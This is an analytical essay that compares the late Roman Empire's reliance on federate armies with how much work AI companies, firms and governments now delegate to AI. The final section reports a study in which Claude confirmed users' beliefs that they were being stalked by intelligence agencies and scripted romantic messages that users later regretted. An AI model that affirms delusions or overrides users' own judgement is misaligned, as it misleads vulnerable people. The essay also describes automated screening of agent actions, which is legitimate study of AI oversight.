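| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
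| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Losing the first province reduces revenue by a sixth but army funding by a quarter, because the other costs stay the same. Suppose defeating a particular invader takes an army of 3.5 units. The emperor could have won with his original four units, but the invader seized a province while the army was busy elsewhere. With three units, the emperor can't win it back or stop the same invader from taking another. When he is down to two provinces, he still collects a third of his original revenue, but the other costs use up all of it and leave nothing for an army.

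A loan of one unit from a neighbouring emperor would bring the army back to four. If the army then recovered the province, the empire could cover its own costs again. This is why the expeditions to Africa were worth enormous sums and why their failure mattered so much.

The emperor could instead hire federates, who were cheaper than regular troops. If they cost half as much for the same strength, an emperor with three units to spend on troops can put two into regulars and one into federates, and field an army as strong as the one he lost. Half of it now consists of federates, although nobody at court has come to prefer them. If the federates then ask for a province instead of wages, revenue falls to four units. That still pays for the regulars, and the army stays as strong as before for as long as the federates turn up. If they don't, the emperor has half an army and no money to replace the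 rest.

The spiral depends on the fixed costs. If the court had also cut its spending by a sixth, the army would have kept 3.33 units, still too few to beat this invader but enough to beat a slightly weaker one. A smaller empire might also have a shorter frontier to defend. The example also doesn't explain why the army was elsewhere when the first province fell.

### The garrison at Batavis

The monk Eugippius recorded the deaths of the men from Batavis who went to collect their comrades' pay. His life of Saint Severinus, written in about 511, some 30 years after the saint's death, says that public money supported soldiers in many towns along the Danube while the Roman Empire stood. When the payments stopped, the units broke up and the frontier was lost, though Batavis held out longer than most. Nobody there knew what had happened to the men on the road until Severinus, reading in his cell,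 closed his book and began to weep. He told the people with him to hurry to the river, which he said was running with human blood. News then came that the current had washed the soldiers' bodies ashore.

In another of his stories, raiders carried off people and cattle from outside the walls of Favianis, further down the Danube. Mamertinus, the officer in charge, told Severinus that he had very few soldiers and hardly any weapons. Severinus urged him to go after the raiders anyway. He did, and his men armed themselves with what the raiders left behind.

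Eugippius wanted to show that Severinus could see distant events, so the detail about the river is doubtful. He had little reason to invent the missing pay. But these were frontier garrisons, not the field army, and the garrison at Batavis evidently expected to find money in Italy. The soldiers may have gone unpaid as much because the roads had become unsafe as because the treasury was empty, and in neither case did anyone in the story choose to replace Roman soldiers with barbarians.

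### How many invaders there were, and whether they held together

Heather's argument depends on the invading groups having been large. He thinks well over 100,000 people, including families, may have entered the Empire uninvited between about 375 and 420. Procopius gives a figure of 80,000 for the people Geiseric led to Africa, and modern historians often reckon that this would mean up to 20,000 warriors. But if the groups that crossed the Rhine in 406 were warbands of 1,000 men each, the two Vandal peoples and the Alans had about 3,000 fighters between them. A government with tens of thousands of soldiers should have been able to deal with 3,000, so its failure would need another explanation, such as emperors fighting each other. Heather replies that the small figure contradicts the ancient accounts, and that most scholars who play down the invasions don't accept it either. However, ancient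 writers are unreliable about numbers, and Heather's own figures rest partly on theirs.

Critics also doubt that such mixed groups could act together for long. The anthropologist Fredrik Barth described group identity as an "evanescent situational construct", something people take up or drop as it suits them. Heather agrees that the groups were new. The Vandals who conquered Africa were an alliance of two Vandal peoples and many Alans that formed only between 406 and 420. But he argues that people can be fiercely loyal even to a recent group, so historians have to judge each group on its own evidence. Alaric's followers held together well enough to fight, bargain and eventually receive a territory. Loose membership probably helped them, since it let Alaric take in thousands of soldiers and runaway slaves between 408 and 410. Elton's finding that barbarians made up a fairly steady share of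 known Roman officers has little bearing on this, because Heather is writing about the armies outside the Roman chain of command.

### The Huns, and what ancient DNA adds

Heather thinks the Huns' westward movement was the most likely cause of both waves. The evidence is fairly strong for the Goths who came to the Danube in 376, but weaker for 405–408, because no surviving writer explains why Radagaisus or the Vandals moved when they did. Guy Halsall reverses the causal order, arguing that Roman civil wars weakened the frontier before the groups crossed it.

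The Huns later did further damage to the western treasury. In Heather's view, the western government recognised the Vandals' conquest of Africa by treaty only because Attila's rise left it no choice. In about 450 the eastern emperor Marcian stopped paying Attila tribute, although he could afford it. Attila then turned west. According to Fischer and López Sánchez, the government in Italy could not afford to buy him off.

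In *Ancient genomes reveal trans-Eurasian connections*, Gnecchi-Ruscone, Rácz and colleagues (2025) use genetic evidence to link the European Huns to the Xiongnu, who had ruled an empire on the Mongolian steppe several centuries earlier. This helps to explain who some of the Huns were, but it can't show that the Huns drove the Vandals across the Rhine.

A 2026 study of 258 genomes from graves in southern Germany is harder to reconcile with the idea that Rome ended in one great migration. Mainz University's *After Rome*, a summary of the work, reports that people of northern European ancestry had been moving south in small groups long before the Western Empire ended. Scientific American adds that they seem to have mixed little with the former Roman soldiers and their families nearby until after the empire fell, when the two groups began to share family graves. This pattern fits Goffart's gradual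 settlement better than an invasion. However, the evidence comes from one stretch of the frontier, and the Goths and Vandals crossed elsewhere. An army that passes through a region in a single season may also leave very few graves. The study is therefore good evidence that both kinds of movement happened, and Heather's argument requires only that the violent kind was large enough to make Rome lose its provinces.

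### Whether the Romans chose to let them in

Heather disputes the view of some historians that Rome admitted the outsiders, made treaties with them and gradually let them take over. Of the major groups that crossed between 376 and the 410s, he finds only two that had permission, the Tervingi and the first party of Anglo-Saxons in Britain, who were three boatloads of hired soldiers, or perhaps 100 men. He doesn't really count the Tervingi as invited, because Valens lacked the troops to keep out both Gothic groups. On this reading, the courtiers who congratulated Valens on his new recruits were putting a good face on a decision he could not avoid.

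He makes the same point about the treaties. The agreement of 382 came after two Roman defeats, the one of 397 after two years of plunder, and the grant of Aquitaine after ten years of Gothic campaigning in the West. Rome hoped to use the Goths against the Vandals and other newcomers, but the Goths were available only because Rome had failed to destroy them.

Roman landowners also came to terms with the new kings eventually. Some scholars think they wanted to escape imperial taxes, but Heather believes they had no real choice once the state could no longer protect their property. Sidonius Apollinaris worked happily with Gothic kings while they still recognised the Empire. He resisted when King Euric began conquering land for himself in the late 460s, but eventually sent a flattering poem to Euric's court. Heather's explanation is convincing for the 470s, but less so for the senators of 397,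 who kept their tenants out of the army while the state still had a chance of defending them.

Heather acknowledges that Gothic strength was not the only reason for the treaty of 397. Eutropius, the eunuch who then ran the eastern government, made peace with Alaric partly so that Stilicho, his rival in the West, would have no excuse to bring an army into eastern territory.

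## The case that Roman civil wars gave the federates their power

Eutropius's deal with Alaric in 397 strengthened a Gothic army in order to keep out a Roman rival. Guy Halsall thinks such alliances shaped most of fifth-century politics. In *Why do we need barbarians* (2011), he describes the barbarians as "consequences" or "components" of the Western Empire's collapse, not causes. In his view, they became powerful because Roman factions needed soldiers to use against each other. If he is right, Rome's trouble came more from rivalry among the Romans who delegated military work than from the delegation itself.

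The Romans had long fought civil wars. Ancient Jew Review's *Made Tyrants by the Victory of Others* counts wars between rival emperors in 48 of the 142 years from 284 to 425, more than one year in three. Omissi (2022), in *Civil war and the end of the Roman Empire*, argues that such wars, more than invasions, brought down the West. Adrian Goldsworthy's 2009 book *How Rome Fell* also puts civil war at the centre, and Michael Kulikowski called a 2012 lecture "The Accidental Suicide of the Roman Empire". These historians need to explain why the later wars were fatal when the Empire had already survived more than a century of them by 395.

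### What changed after 395

Halsall argues in *Barbarian Migrations and the birth of medieval Europe* (2017) that the emperors stopped doing their job. A fourth-century emperor often lived near the frontier, at Trier or Sirmium, and kept his best troops with him, officially to fight barbarians, though he needed them at least as much against usurpers. He also shared out offices and favours among the leading families of each region, so that few had a reason to back a rival. Honorius was ten when he inherited the West in 395, and he proved no more capable as an adult. Stilicho, who governed for him, had to spend much of his time defending his own position at court.

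Even a forceful emperor found the provinces hard to supervise. In an earlier book, *Barbarian Migrations and the Roman West, 376-568*, Halsall retells a story from the reign of Valentinian I. When raiders attacked Lepcis Magna, in modern Libya, its citizens asked Romanus, the commander in Africa, for help. He demanded supplies and 4,000 camels, and left when he didn't get them. The citizens complained to Valentinian, who sent a tribune named Palladius with the army's pay and orders to report back. Romanus had his officers leave most of the pay with Palladius, then threatened to denounce him for stealing it. Palladius reported that the citizens had no cause for complaint, and Valentinian sentenced the two men who had shown Palladius the damage to have their tongues cut out, though they escaped. Ammianus, who tells the story, probably simplified it, but it shows how easily a distant commander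 could corrupt the emperor's only inspector.

After 395 the western court was weaker and further from northern Gaul. It had moved from Trier to Milan in 381, and it later withdrew to Ravenna. Northern Gaul's economy had depended largely on supplying the frontier armies and the officials around them, and Halsall connects the court's departure with abandoned villas and declining towns there. A rebellion began in Britain in 406 and spread to Gaul and Spain, and usurpers kept the West in civil war for the next eight years.

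Halsall thinks the frontier failed for similar reasons. Kings beyond the Rhine and Danube had relied on Roman gifts to keep their followers. When the gifts became unreliable, rivals overthrew some of these kings, who fled into the Empire, as the losers of barbarian power struggles had done for centuries. The Romans seem to have withdrawn most of the Rhine garrisons for their civil wars, so Frankish kings did most of the fighting against the Vandals and Alans at the Rhine crossing.

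He even explains the crisis of 376 this way. Valens needed a victory over barbarians to look like a proper emperor, so he ravaged Gothic territory between 367 and 369. He then cut off the gifts and most of the trade on which the Gothic ruler Athanaric depended. Athanaric lost authority, the Goths fought among themselves, the Huns joined in, and the losing factions came to the Danube. Two years later Valens attacked at Adrianople without waiting for his nephew Gratian, because he did not want to share the credit.

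This account is weakest where it connects lost subsidies to the invasions of 405–406. Archaeologists have found signs of crisis along the North Sea coast around 400, but Halsall's explanation of why the Vandals moved is as much an inference as Heather's. His argument about the army is stronger. Theodosius destroyed the western field army at the river Frigidus in 394, and what remained of it spent much of the next two decades fighting other Romans. These civil wars could explain many of the regiments missing from the *Notitia*, even without losses to the Goths.

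### Alaric's search for a command

Alaric had led Gothic troops for Theodosius in the campaign of 394 and expected a promotion. He didn't get it, and in 395 he rebelled. The following year his men occupied the Peloponnese, and for more than a year the eastern government did nothing to remove them. Stilicho landed there in 397 but let Alaric go after some fighting. Novo Scriptorium's *Alaric the ambitious; Stilicho the tactician; Honorius and Arcadius the incapable* (2019) describes the fighting as "perhaps only make-believe". Eutropius then made Alaric the general in charge of Illyricum, a Balkan region that both courts claimed. The poet Claudian, who worked for Stilicho, later had Alaric boast that Roman towns were forging weapons for him on legitimate orders.

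A post like this was secure only while the minister who had granted it held power. Eutropius fell in 399, and by 401 Alaric was leading his army into Italy. World History Encyclopedia reports that in 402 he demanded grain and citizenship for his people and a generalship for himself. Stilicho drove him back, but a few years later hired him to help take Illyricum from the East. The campaign never happened, because Radagaisus invaded Italy and the usurper Constantine III seized Gaul. Alaric demanded 4,000 pounds of gold in compensation, and Stilicho persuaded the Senate to pay.

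Honorius had Stilicho executed in August 408, and the new ministers wanted nothing to do with Stilicho's Gothic ally, Alaric. Alaric blockaded Rome until its citizens paid him to stop. The historian Zosimus describes the negotiations that followed in 409. Alaric first asked for gold and grain every year and for land in north-eastern Italy, Noricum and Dalmatia. The court's chief negotiator wrote privately to Honorius that a generalship might persuade Alaric to accept less. Honorius was willing to give gold and grain but refused the rank. Alaric was furious, but he soon reduced his demands to Noricum, a war-torn province that paid little tax, and as much grain as the emperor thought fit. He no longer asked for gold or an office, but the court still refused.

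Alaric then set up the senator Priscus Attalus as emperor, and Attalus gave him the generalship. But Heraclian, the commander in Africa, stayed loyal to Honorius and sent Rome's grain to Ravenna. In 410 Alaric deposed Attalus so that he could negotiate with Honorius again. This time Sarus, Stilicho's former Gothic client, wrecked the talks. Wijnendaele thinks Sarus prevented Alaric from becoming Stilicho's successor in the western high command. Alaric's men sacked Rome on 24 August, and he died later that year without a Roman post.

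When Alaric held no Roman office, he called himself king of the Goths, a title that Romans accepted for a foreigner and that let him bargain. Halsall finds that later leaders did the same, and knows of no fifth-century barbarian commander who preferred a kingdom to a place at the centre of the Empire. Bileta points out that laws from these years call Alaric's troops *foederati* when they were fighting for the emperor and *barbari* when they were fighting against him.

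Halsall and Kulikowski both see Alaric as the leader of a mutinous army, not of the people who had crossed the Danube in 376. Heather finds this unconvincing, and points to the wagons, women and children that ancient writers mention among the invaders. Halsall replies with a photograph from the Crimean War showing a wagon and a woman at the cookhouse of a British cavalry regiment. His point is fair, since Roman armies also travelled with families. But Alaric's followers did not break up when Rome stopped paying them, as an ordinary regiment would have. Whether they began as an army or a people, by 408 they could stay together without Rome's approval.

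The two courts had built up this independence by employing Alaric against each other and leaving him armed when they dismissed him. Still, Honorius had reason to refuse him the generalship, because as supreme general Alaric would have commanded what was left of the regular army as well as his own men, and no one could have removed him.

### How generals came to own their armies

The same was already true of several Roman commanders. Wijnendaele traces how the western government lost the power to dismiss its generals. After the Persians captured the city of Amida in 359, Constantius II dismissed Ursicinus, one of his most senior commanders, who accepted the decision. The future emperors Valentinian I and Theodosius also accepted dismissal early in their careers. But in the early 390s Valentinian II tried to dismiss Arbogast and failed, and after that a dominant general usually stayed in power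 until he died. Giving up a command could also be dangerous, as two generals were murdered soon after accepting their dismissal by Honorius following Stilicho's fall. Commanders therefore had good reason, for their own safety, to keep soldiers who would stay with them after they left office.

Commanders needed money to keep their retainers. Gildo commanded in Africa for twelve years and became so rich that, after his revolt failed in 398, the government set up a special department to run his estates. Bonifatius, who took over the African command without permission in the 420s, let his retainers plunder the countryside, and Augustine, the bishop of Hippo, rebuked him for it. But Bonifatius needed these men for his own safety, and they depended on him for their living. When his son-in-law Sebastian later fell from favour in Constantinople, Sebastian's retainers turned to piracy.

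Commanders also married their daughters to their officers. When Heraclian sailed to Italy against the general Constantius in 413, he left his son-in-law in charge of Africa, probably to protect his base there. By the 460s arrangements like this had made some commands hereditary. Marcellinus controlled Dalmatia with his own army, and after his murder Julius Nepos, apparently his nephew, took over. In northern Gaul, Syagrius eventually inherited the position of his father, Aegidius. *Late Roman Warlords* (MacGeorge 2002) studies these men and their regions, and considers whether Marcellinus belonged to the western or the eastern side. Wijnendaele thinks people at the time found it just as hard to tell who was on whose side.

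Most of these men were Romans, and so were the three generals who fought for supremacy after Valentinian III became emperor as a small boy. One of them, Aetius, lost a battle to Bonifatius in 432 and fled. He came back with an army of Huns and demanded the supreme command, but not the throne. Wijnendaele calls this kind of politics "the poor-man's usurpation", because a general could gain most of an emperor's power by removing another general, whose position had no legal basis. Emperors kept their title, and everyone involved could claim to be loyal.

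The clearest case in which a quarrel among Romans increased the power of federates came after 461. Ricimer, who controlled the government in Italy, needed help against Aegidius, who commanded the Roman army in Gaul. His government therefore ceded Narbonne, which had withstood a long Gothic siege in 437, to the king of the Goths, and gave Aegidius's rank to the king of the Burgundians.

Lost revenue made these private armies more common, as Wijnendaele acknowledges, because a general whose government could not pay his men had to provide for them himself. But the process began before those losses. Arbogast defied his emperor before the invasions of 405–406, and Gildo, Heraclian and Bonifatius all rebelled before the Vandals took Carthage. It is harder to know whether these generals were richer than earlier ones. Arbogast seized the entire western army although he reportedly owned no more than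 a common soldier.

### Tax shares or land

Historians long believed that when the Roman government could not pay its troops from the treasury, it gave them land instead. *A Historiographical Conundrum* (Liam, 2018) traces this view to a book that Gaupp published in 1844. Roman law entitled a soldier on the move to a third of the house where he was billeted. Gaupp and his successors thought the government had extended this rule from houses to whole estates when it settled barbarians. In *Barbarians and Romans, A.D. 418-584* (1980), Goffart argued that the settlers received tax revenue rather than land, so landowners kept their estates and paid some of their tax to a Goth or a Burgundian.

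An example shows why this would have been attractive and why it was risky. Suppose a district owes 6,000 *solidi* a year in tax, and the treasury uses the money to pay 1,000 soldiers six *solidi* each. The emperor then assigns each soldier to a landowner who owes six *solidi*. The treasury receives and spends 6,000 *solidi* less, and it saves the cost of collecting and transporting the money. Soldiers also no longer have to cross the Alps to fetch their pay, as the men of Batavis did.

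But the emperor can no longer punish a mutiny by keeping the soldiers' pay in Ravenna. He would have to send other soldiers to take the income from armed men already collecting it. If he orders the unit to another province, the soldiers must leave their income behind or trust him to replace it. Their sons will probably expect to inherit it. The budget still balances, but the hired soldiers now own part of the state's revenue.

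Goffart's theory explains why so few Roman landowners complained. They wrote many letters, and they would probably have protested more if the government had taken a third or more of their land. Some later documents from Italy also fit the theory. In one letter, Cassiodorus, a minister of the Ostrogothic king, lets a community pay its "thirds" together with its ordinary tax, which makes sense if a third was a yearly payment and not a piece of land.

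The evidence from Gaul is less favourable. According to a Burgundian law, the settlers had received two-thirds of the land and one-third of the slaves. The law also has separate rules for woodland and orchards, and is hard to read as a list of tax receipts. An anonymous chronicler reports that in 442 some Alans, whom Aetius had given land to share with the inhabitants, drove out the owners by force. However, the Burgundian law dates from around 500, almost 60 years after the settlement, and by then a share of an estate's tax might have turned into a share of the estate. The nobleman Paulinus of Pella, who lost most of his property in Gaul, says that a Goth once sent him money for a small farm. The payment was less than the farm was worth, but the Goth would probably not have paid at all if he had been entitled to take it.

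The Gothic settlement in Aquitaine in 418 is the most important case and the least certain, because no surviving text describes its terms. Halsall thinks later emperors paid their recruits partly in delegated taxes and partly by settling them on land, and practice may well have varied between regions. Jean Durliat went further than Goffart and argued that the Roman tax system survived well into the Middle Ages. Liebeschuetz has criticised both theories.

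### What happened when soldiers lived off the land

Chris Wickham's *Framing the Early Middle Ages* (2005) examines the longer-term effects. The Roman state collected taxes mainly to pay its army. The kings who replaced it in the West had armies of landowners, who served because they held land and expected to gain more, so these kings needed much less tax. Taxes were laborious and unpopular to collect, and in Gaul the Frankish kings gradually let them lapse. They came to live mainly off their own estates and rewarded followers with land.

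This made rulers weaker in the long run. A king could stop paying wages, but each estate he gave away left him with less to give next time and gave its new owner a local base from which to resist him. Wickham contrasts the West with the Arab conquerors of Egypt and Syria, who kept most of their soldiers in garrison towns and paid them from taxes. Their state remained far richer than the western kingdoms. The comparison suggests that conquest by outsiders need not destroy a tax system, and that how a new government supports its soldiers may matter more than where they come from.

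Wickham's argument doesn't depend on whether Goffart is right. The change began at once if settlers received land in 418, and took a few generations if they received taxes. Goffart sees a distant descendant of the tax shares in ninth-century Gaul. As *How Roman Taxes Became Medieval Military Service* (2026) explains, under King Charles the Bald the holders of lords' estates owed service in the royal army, while their tenants owed payments to the government. Goffart compares this with the late Roman division between taxpayers and the soldiers who lived on their taxes. The resemblance is intriguing, but the two systems are more than 400 years apart.

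### Heather's and Ward-Perkins's replies

*Rome's Fall and Europe's Rise* (2007), a review of several books on the period, describes how firmly Ward-Perkins and Heather reject the idea of an orderly handover. Ward-Perkins writes of a "modern mirage of an accommodating and peaceful fifth century". He grants that the Roman economy was fragile because it depended on specialists and long-distance trade, but thinks it took violent outsiders to break it. Other scholars think people chose to live in smaller towns or build in wood, but he thinks they were making the best of a disaster. Heather calls the invasions an "exogenous shock", meaning one from outside a healthy system.

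These are better answers to Goffart than to Halsall, who never claims that the fifth century was peaceful. Halsall criticises Goffart for treating the migrations as irrelevant to a fall that, in Goffart's later work, hardly happened. Ward-Perkins accepts that Roman disunity mattered. In a passage quoted in Energy Skeptic's *Book review of "Empires and Barbarians"*, he writes that the Empire needed "a concerted and united effort" against the Goths and the other invaders. He and Halsall therefore agree on more than their slogans suggest, but they differ over whether the Romans would have lost the West without the invaders and whether the invaders could have won without the civil wars.

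Africa best supports Heather's argument. Halsall concedes that it was probably the only province that barbarians conquered directly from the Empire, but he replies that the Vandals still wanted a place inside the Empire. Their king's son Huneric was betrothed to Valentinian III's daughter, and their raids on the West stopped in 442 and resumed only after Valentinian's murder in 455. Halsall may well be right about what the Vandals wanted, but the Empire still did not get Africa's taxes back. Civil war did, however, help the Vandals get into Africa. In 427 and 428, just before they crossed from Spain, the court was fighting Bonifatius for control of the province, and one of the generals it sent had his own colleagues murdered.

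The survival of the eastern half of the Empire is a difficulty for Halsall's argument. Arcadius was hardly more capable than Honorius, his ministers also plotted against one another, and in 400 a Gothic general briefly controlled Constantinople. But the East survived, and it kept Egypt and its other rich provinces, which fits Heather's argument. Halsall's side could answer that the East divided its field army among several generals of equal rank, while the West put one general above the rest, which gave every ambitious officer the same post to fight for. Both explanations fit, and we can't tell how much each contributed with only two halves to compare.

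A more exact date for the Rhine crossing would help show whether the invasion caused the civil war. Halsall allows that the crossing may have happened at the end of either 405 or 406, and the British rebellion began in 406. If the Vandals crossed in 405, the army in Britain may have rebelled because Honorius had failed to protect Gaul, and the invasion would have caused the civil war. If they crossed at the end of 406, the rebellion was already under way. Records of where each lost regiment was destroyed would help even more. A single tax register from Aquitaine in the 420s might be enough to test Goffart's theory, if it showed whether landowners near Toulouse were paying a Goth or had lost their fields to him.

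## How much economic and administrative work has been handed to AI

Records a little like that missing tax register exist for delegation to AI, but the companies doing the delegating write most of them. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

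Most of the figures also count how many people use AI, but the argument depends more on what AI is allowed to decide and whether people could manage without it. Suppose clerks at an insurance office ask a chatbot to draft letters. If a clerk reads each letter before sending it, the office is only using AI. If the letters go out unread, the office has given the AI authority. The office depends on the AI if it could no longer answer its post without that help. This can happen even when clerks read every letter, for instance because the amount of post has doubled since the office began using the chatbot.

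### Inside the AI companies

AI companies have probably delegated more than anyone else. The Decoder puts Claude's share of the code written at Anthropic at over 90%, while The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives a lower figure. Neither figure shows how much authority engineers have handed over, because they may have specified, read and approved every line. The figures are also a poor measure of productivity. In October 2025 a writer on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. Models have improved greatly since then, so the guess may now be too low.

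*Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from 1% in March, on a scale that the non-profit Epoch AI developed. AI worked with people on more than 90% of the research, and Anthropic said that Claude was fully autonomous in none of it. The company used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate depends partly on work delegated to AI. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, outside evaluators will get access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which should make later figures easier to trust.

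About 30,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screens each action before the agent can carry it out. That month it screened more than a billion actions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. At one decision a second, this would have taken about 1,700 people working full-time, so software presumably does nearly all the screening. Anthropic has therefore delegated much of the supervision along with the work. The number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones got through.

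EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents finish a research task without human help. In October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Between August and mid-October, success rates ranged from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over, rather than gains in the agents' ability. This caveat matters less for measuring delegation, because researchers who learn which tasks to hand over are also delegating more effectively.

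OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people at the company still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what its AI agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a person to step in at least once. By mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, but that compares hours, and an agent can run for hours without making progress.

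The same company has published one of the few figures on dependence. In a survey that EconoTimes describes, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents, though the question was hypothetical. A smaller sign is that attendance has fallen at the sessions several OpenAI teams held to help researchers with faulty experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

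AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes in October, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The lab saw no significant speed-up in its own progress at the time. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI systems helping to improve their successors were a major factor in four Gemini releases within about five weeks, and that people would keep oversight (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). The accounts conflict over how much AI speeds up the work, but in both, people remain in charge of it.

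The Next Web reports that Anthropic has found human code review now limits how fast it can work. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that when only part of a job gets faster, the rest limits the overall gain. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 80 for writing the code and 20 for reviewing it. An AI that writes the code instantly cuts the project to 20 hours, a fivefold gain. After that, the only ways to go faster are to review less or hand the review to AI. Anthropic may well keep its human reviewers, but as the AI improves, keeping them will slow the company more relative to how fast it could work without them.

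### Firms, jobs and the labour share

Elsewhere in the economy, many people use AI but few organisations seem to depend on it. According to Census Bureau figures from late 2026, a quarter of US businesses used it, as did more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup found in the third quarter that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before.

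A firm that would earn about as much without AI probably does not depend on it. However, a firm's profits could also stay flat after it adopts AI because its rivals adopted the same tools and passed the savings on to customers. Each firm would then need AI to survive even though it earned no extra profit from it, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues predict. Surveys of profits cannot distinguish these two cases.

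In November the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. They attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause. The decline began when few firms had delegated much to AI, so something else must have started it. But if AI is now sustaining it, the people who would have been hired cannot strike in response, because they do not work for these firms.

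A 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones. The token-tax paper *Position* misreports this as a 16% rise in unemployment in exposed early-career jobs. The two measures differ because some young people who would have held those jobs will have found other work. The finding fits the idea that firms first stop hiring beginners, though it covers a small part of the workforce.

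Labour's share of income should eventually reflect all of this delegation, so the theory gives it a lot of weight. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% of output in the non-farm business sector in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. (This series excludes government and farming, so it isn't comparable with the figure of about 60% of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues use.) But the share had been drifting down since about 2000, long before chatbots could do office work, and it reached the record low before most of the delegation at Anthropic and OpenAI. The low is therefore weak evidence about AI, although it is a warning about the decline that AI is joining.

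*Position* reproduces a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for how a falling labour share would affect governments. The most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of GDP, is (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxed. The table uses an invented value of 0.5 for ε.

| Labour's share of income (1 − α) | Most that labour taxes can raise, as a share of GDP | Share of wages the government would take |
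|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46.2% | 77% |
| 30% | 26.1% | 87% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 95% |

Raising the tax rate can't make up for the lost revenue. In the last row, the government takes nearly everything that workers earn and still collects less than a tenth of GDP. Real governments stay well below these limits, so they would have some time to find other taxes before the limits mattered.

The labour share can fall without institutions needing people any less. Between about 1790 and 1830, a period economists call Engel's Pause, British wages stagnated while output per worker rose quickly. Workers lacked the bargaining power to claim the gains, but the mills could not have run without them, and wages later recovered. Distinguishing such a pause from disempowerment requires knowing whether employers could do without the workers or were only underpaying them.

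### Governments

Evidence on governments comes mostly from single cases, and the best-documented ones are older than the AI companies' figures. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed an ordinance written by ChatGPT. Ramiro Rosário, a councillor, had asked it for a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The Associated Press reported that he put the text to his 35 colleagues unchanged, without telling them where it came from, and they approved it unanimously. The council kept its authority, since it could have rejected or amended the draft and could still repeal the law, but the other members did not know there was any delegation to supervise. *Who's in Charge?* notes that British MPs also appear to use AI to help write speeches, though the evidence is a statistical analysis of the words in parliamentary transcripts.

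Nevada went further with unemployment benefits. In 2024 the state agreed to pay Google for a system that would read the transcripts and evidence from appeals and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would review and could change. Gizmodo, which reported the plan, quoted a legal-aid lawyer who doubted that the review would mean much, because the state would save the time it hoped for only if referees read quickly. She also pointed out that a Nevada court can't replace a referee's findings of fact with its own, so if the AI invented a fact and the referee missed it, the court might be unable to correct the error.

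In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised tenders free of corruption. Despite the striking title, this is perhaps the case with the least delegation, because the decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running Diella. Voters unhappy with Diella therefore knew whom to blame, whereas most Porto Alegre residents could not have said whom to blame for their water-meter law.

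### *Who's in Charge?*

*Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of how individuals delegate to AI, analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Of its four researchers, two also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and two worked at Anthropic.

By their definition, people are situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is scrubland. It might press her to put jobs ahead of wildlife even though she cares more about wildlife. Or she might let the AI draft her public comment and send one that argues for something other than her own view. Losing a skill counts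 only if the skill was needed for seeing, judging or acting well, so a sailor who gives up navigating by the stars for GPS is no less empowered.

A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly rated the *potential* for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. A separate tool grouped descriptions of similar conversations so nobody had to read users' messages.

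| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis | about 0.3% |

In the severe cases, Claude told some users that their suspicions of being stalked by intelligence agencies were "CONFIRMED". For others, it wrote romantic messages word for word and said how many hours to wait before sending them, and some of these users later regretted it. The researchers found no sign that anyone had adopted a value judgement that was not their own, but that would be hard to spot in a transcript. At the same rates, a service handling 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

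Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of the total. In a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, it became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with the sharpest rise around June 2025. It also became more common within the riskiest subjects, so a change of topics can't be the whole explanation. But people may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or satisfied users may have stopped leaving ratings.

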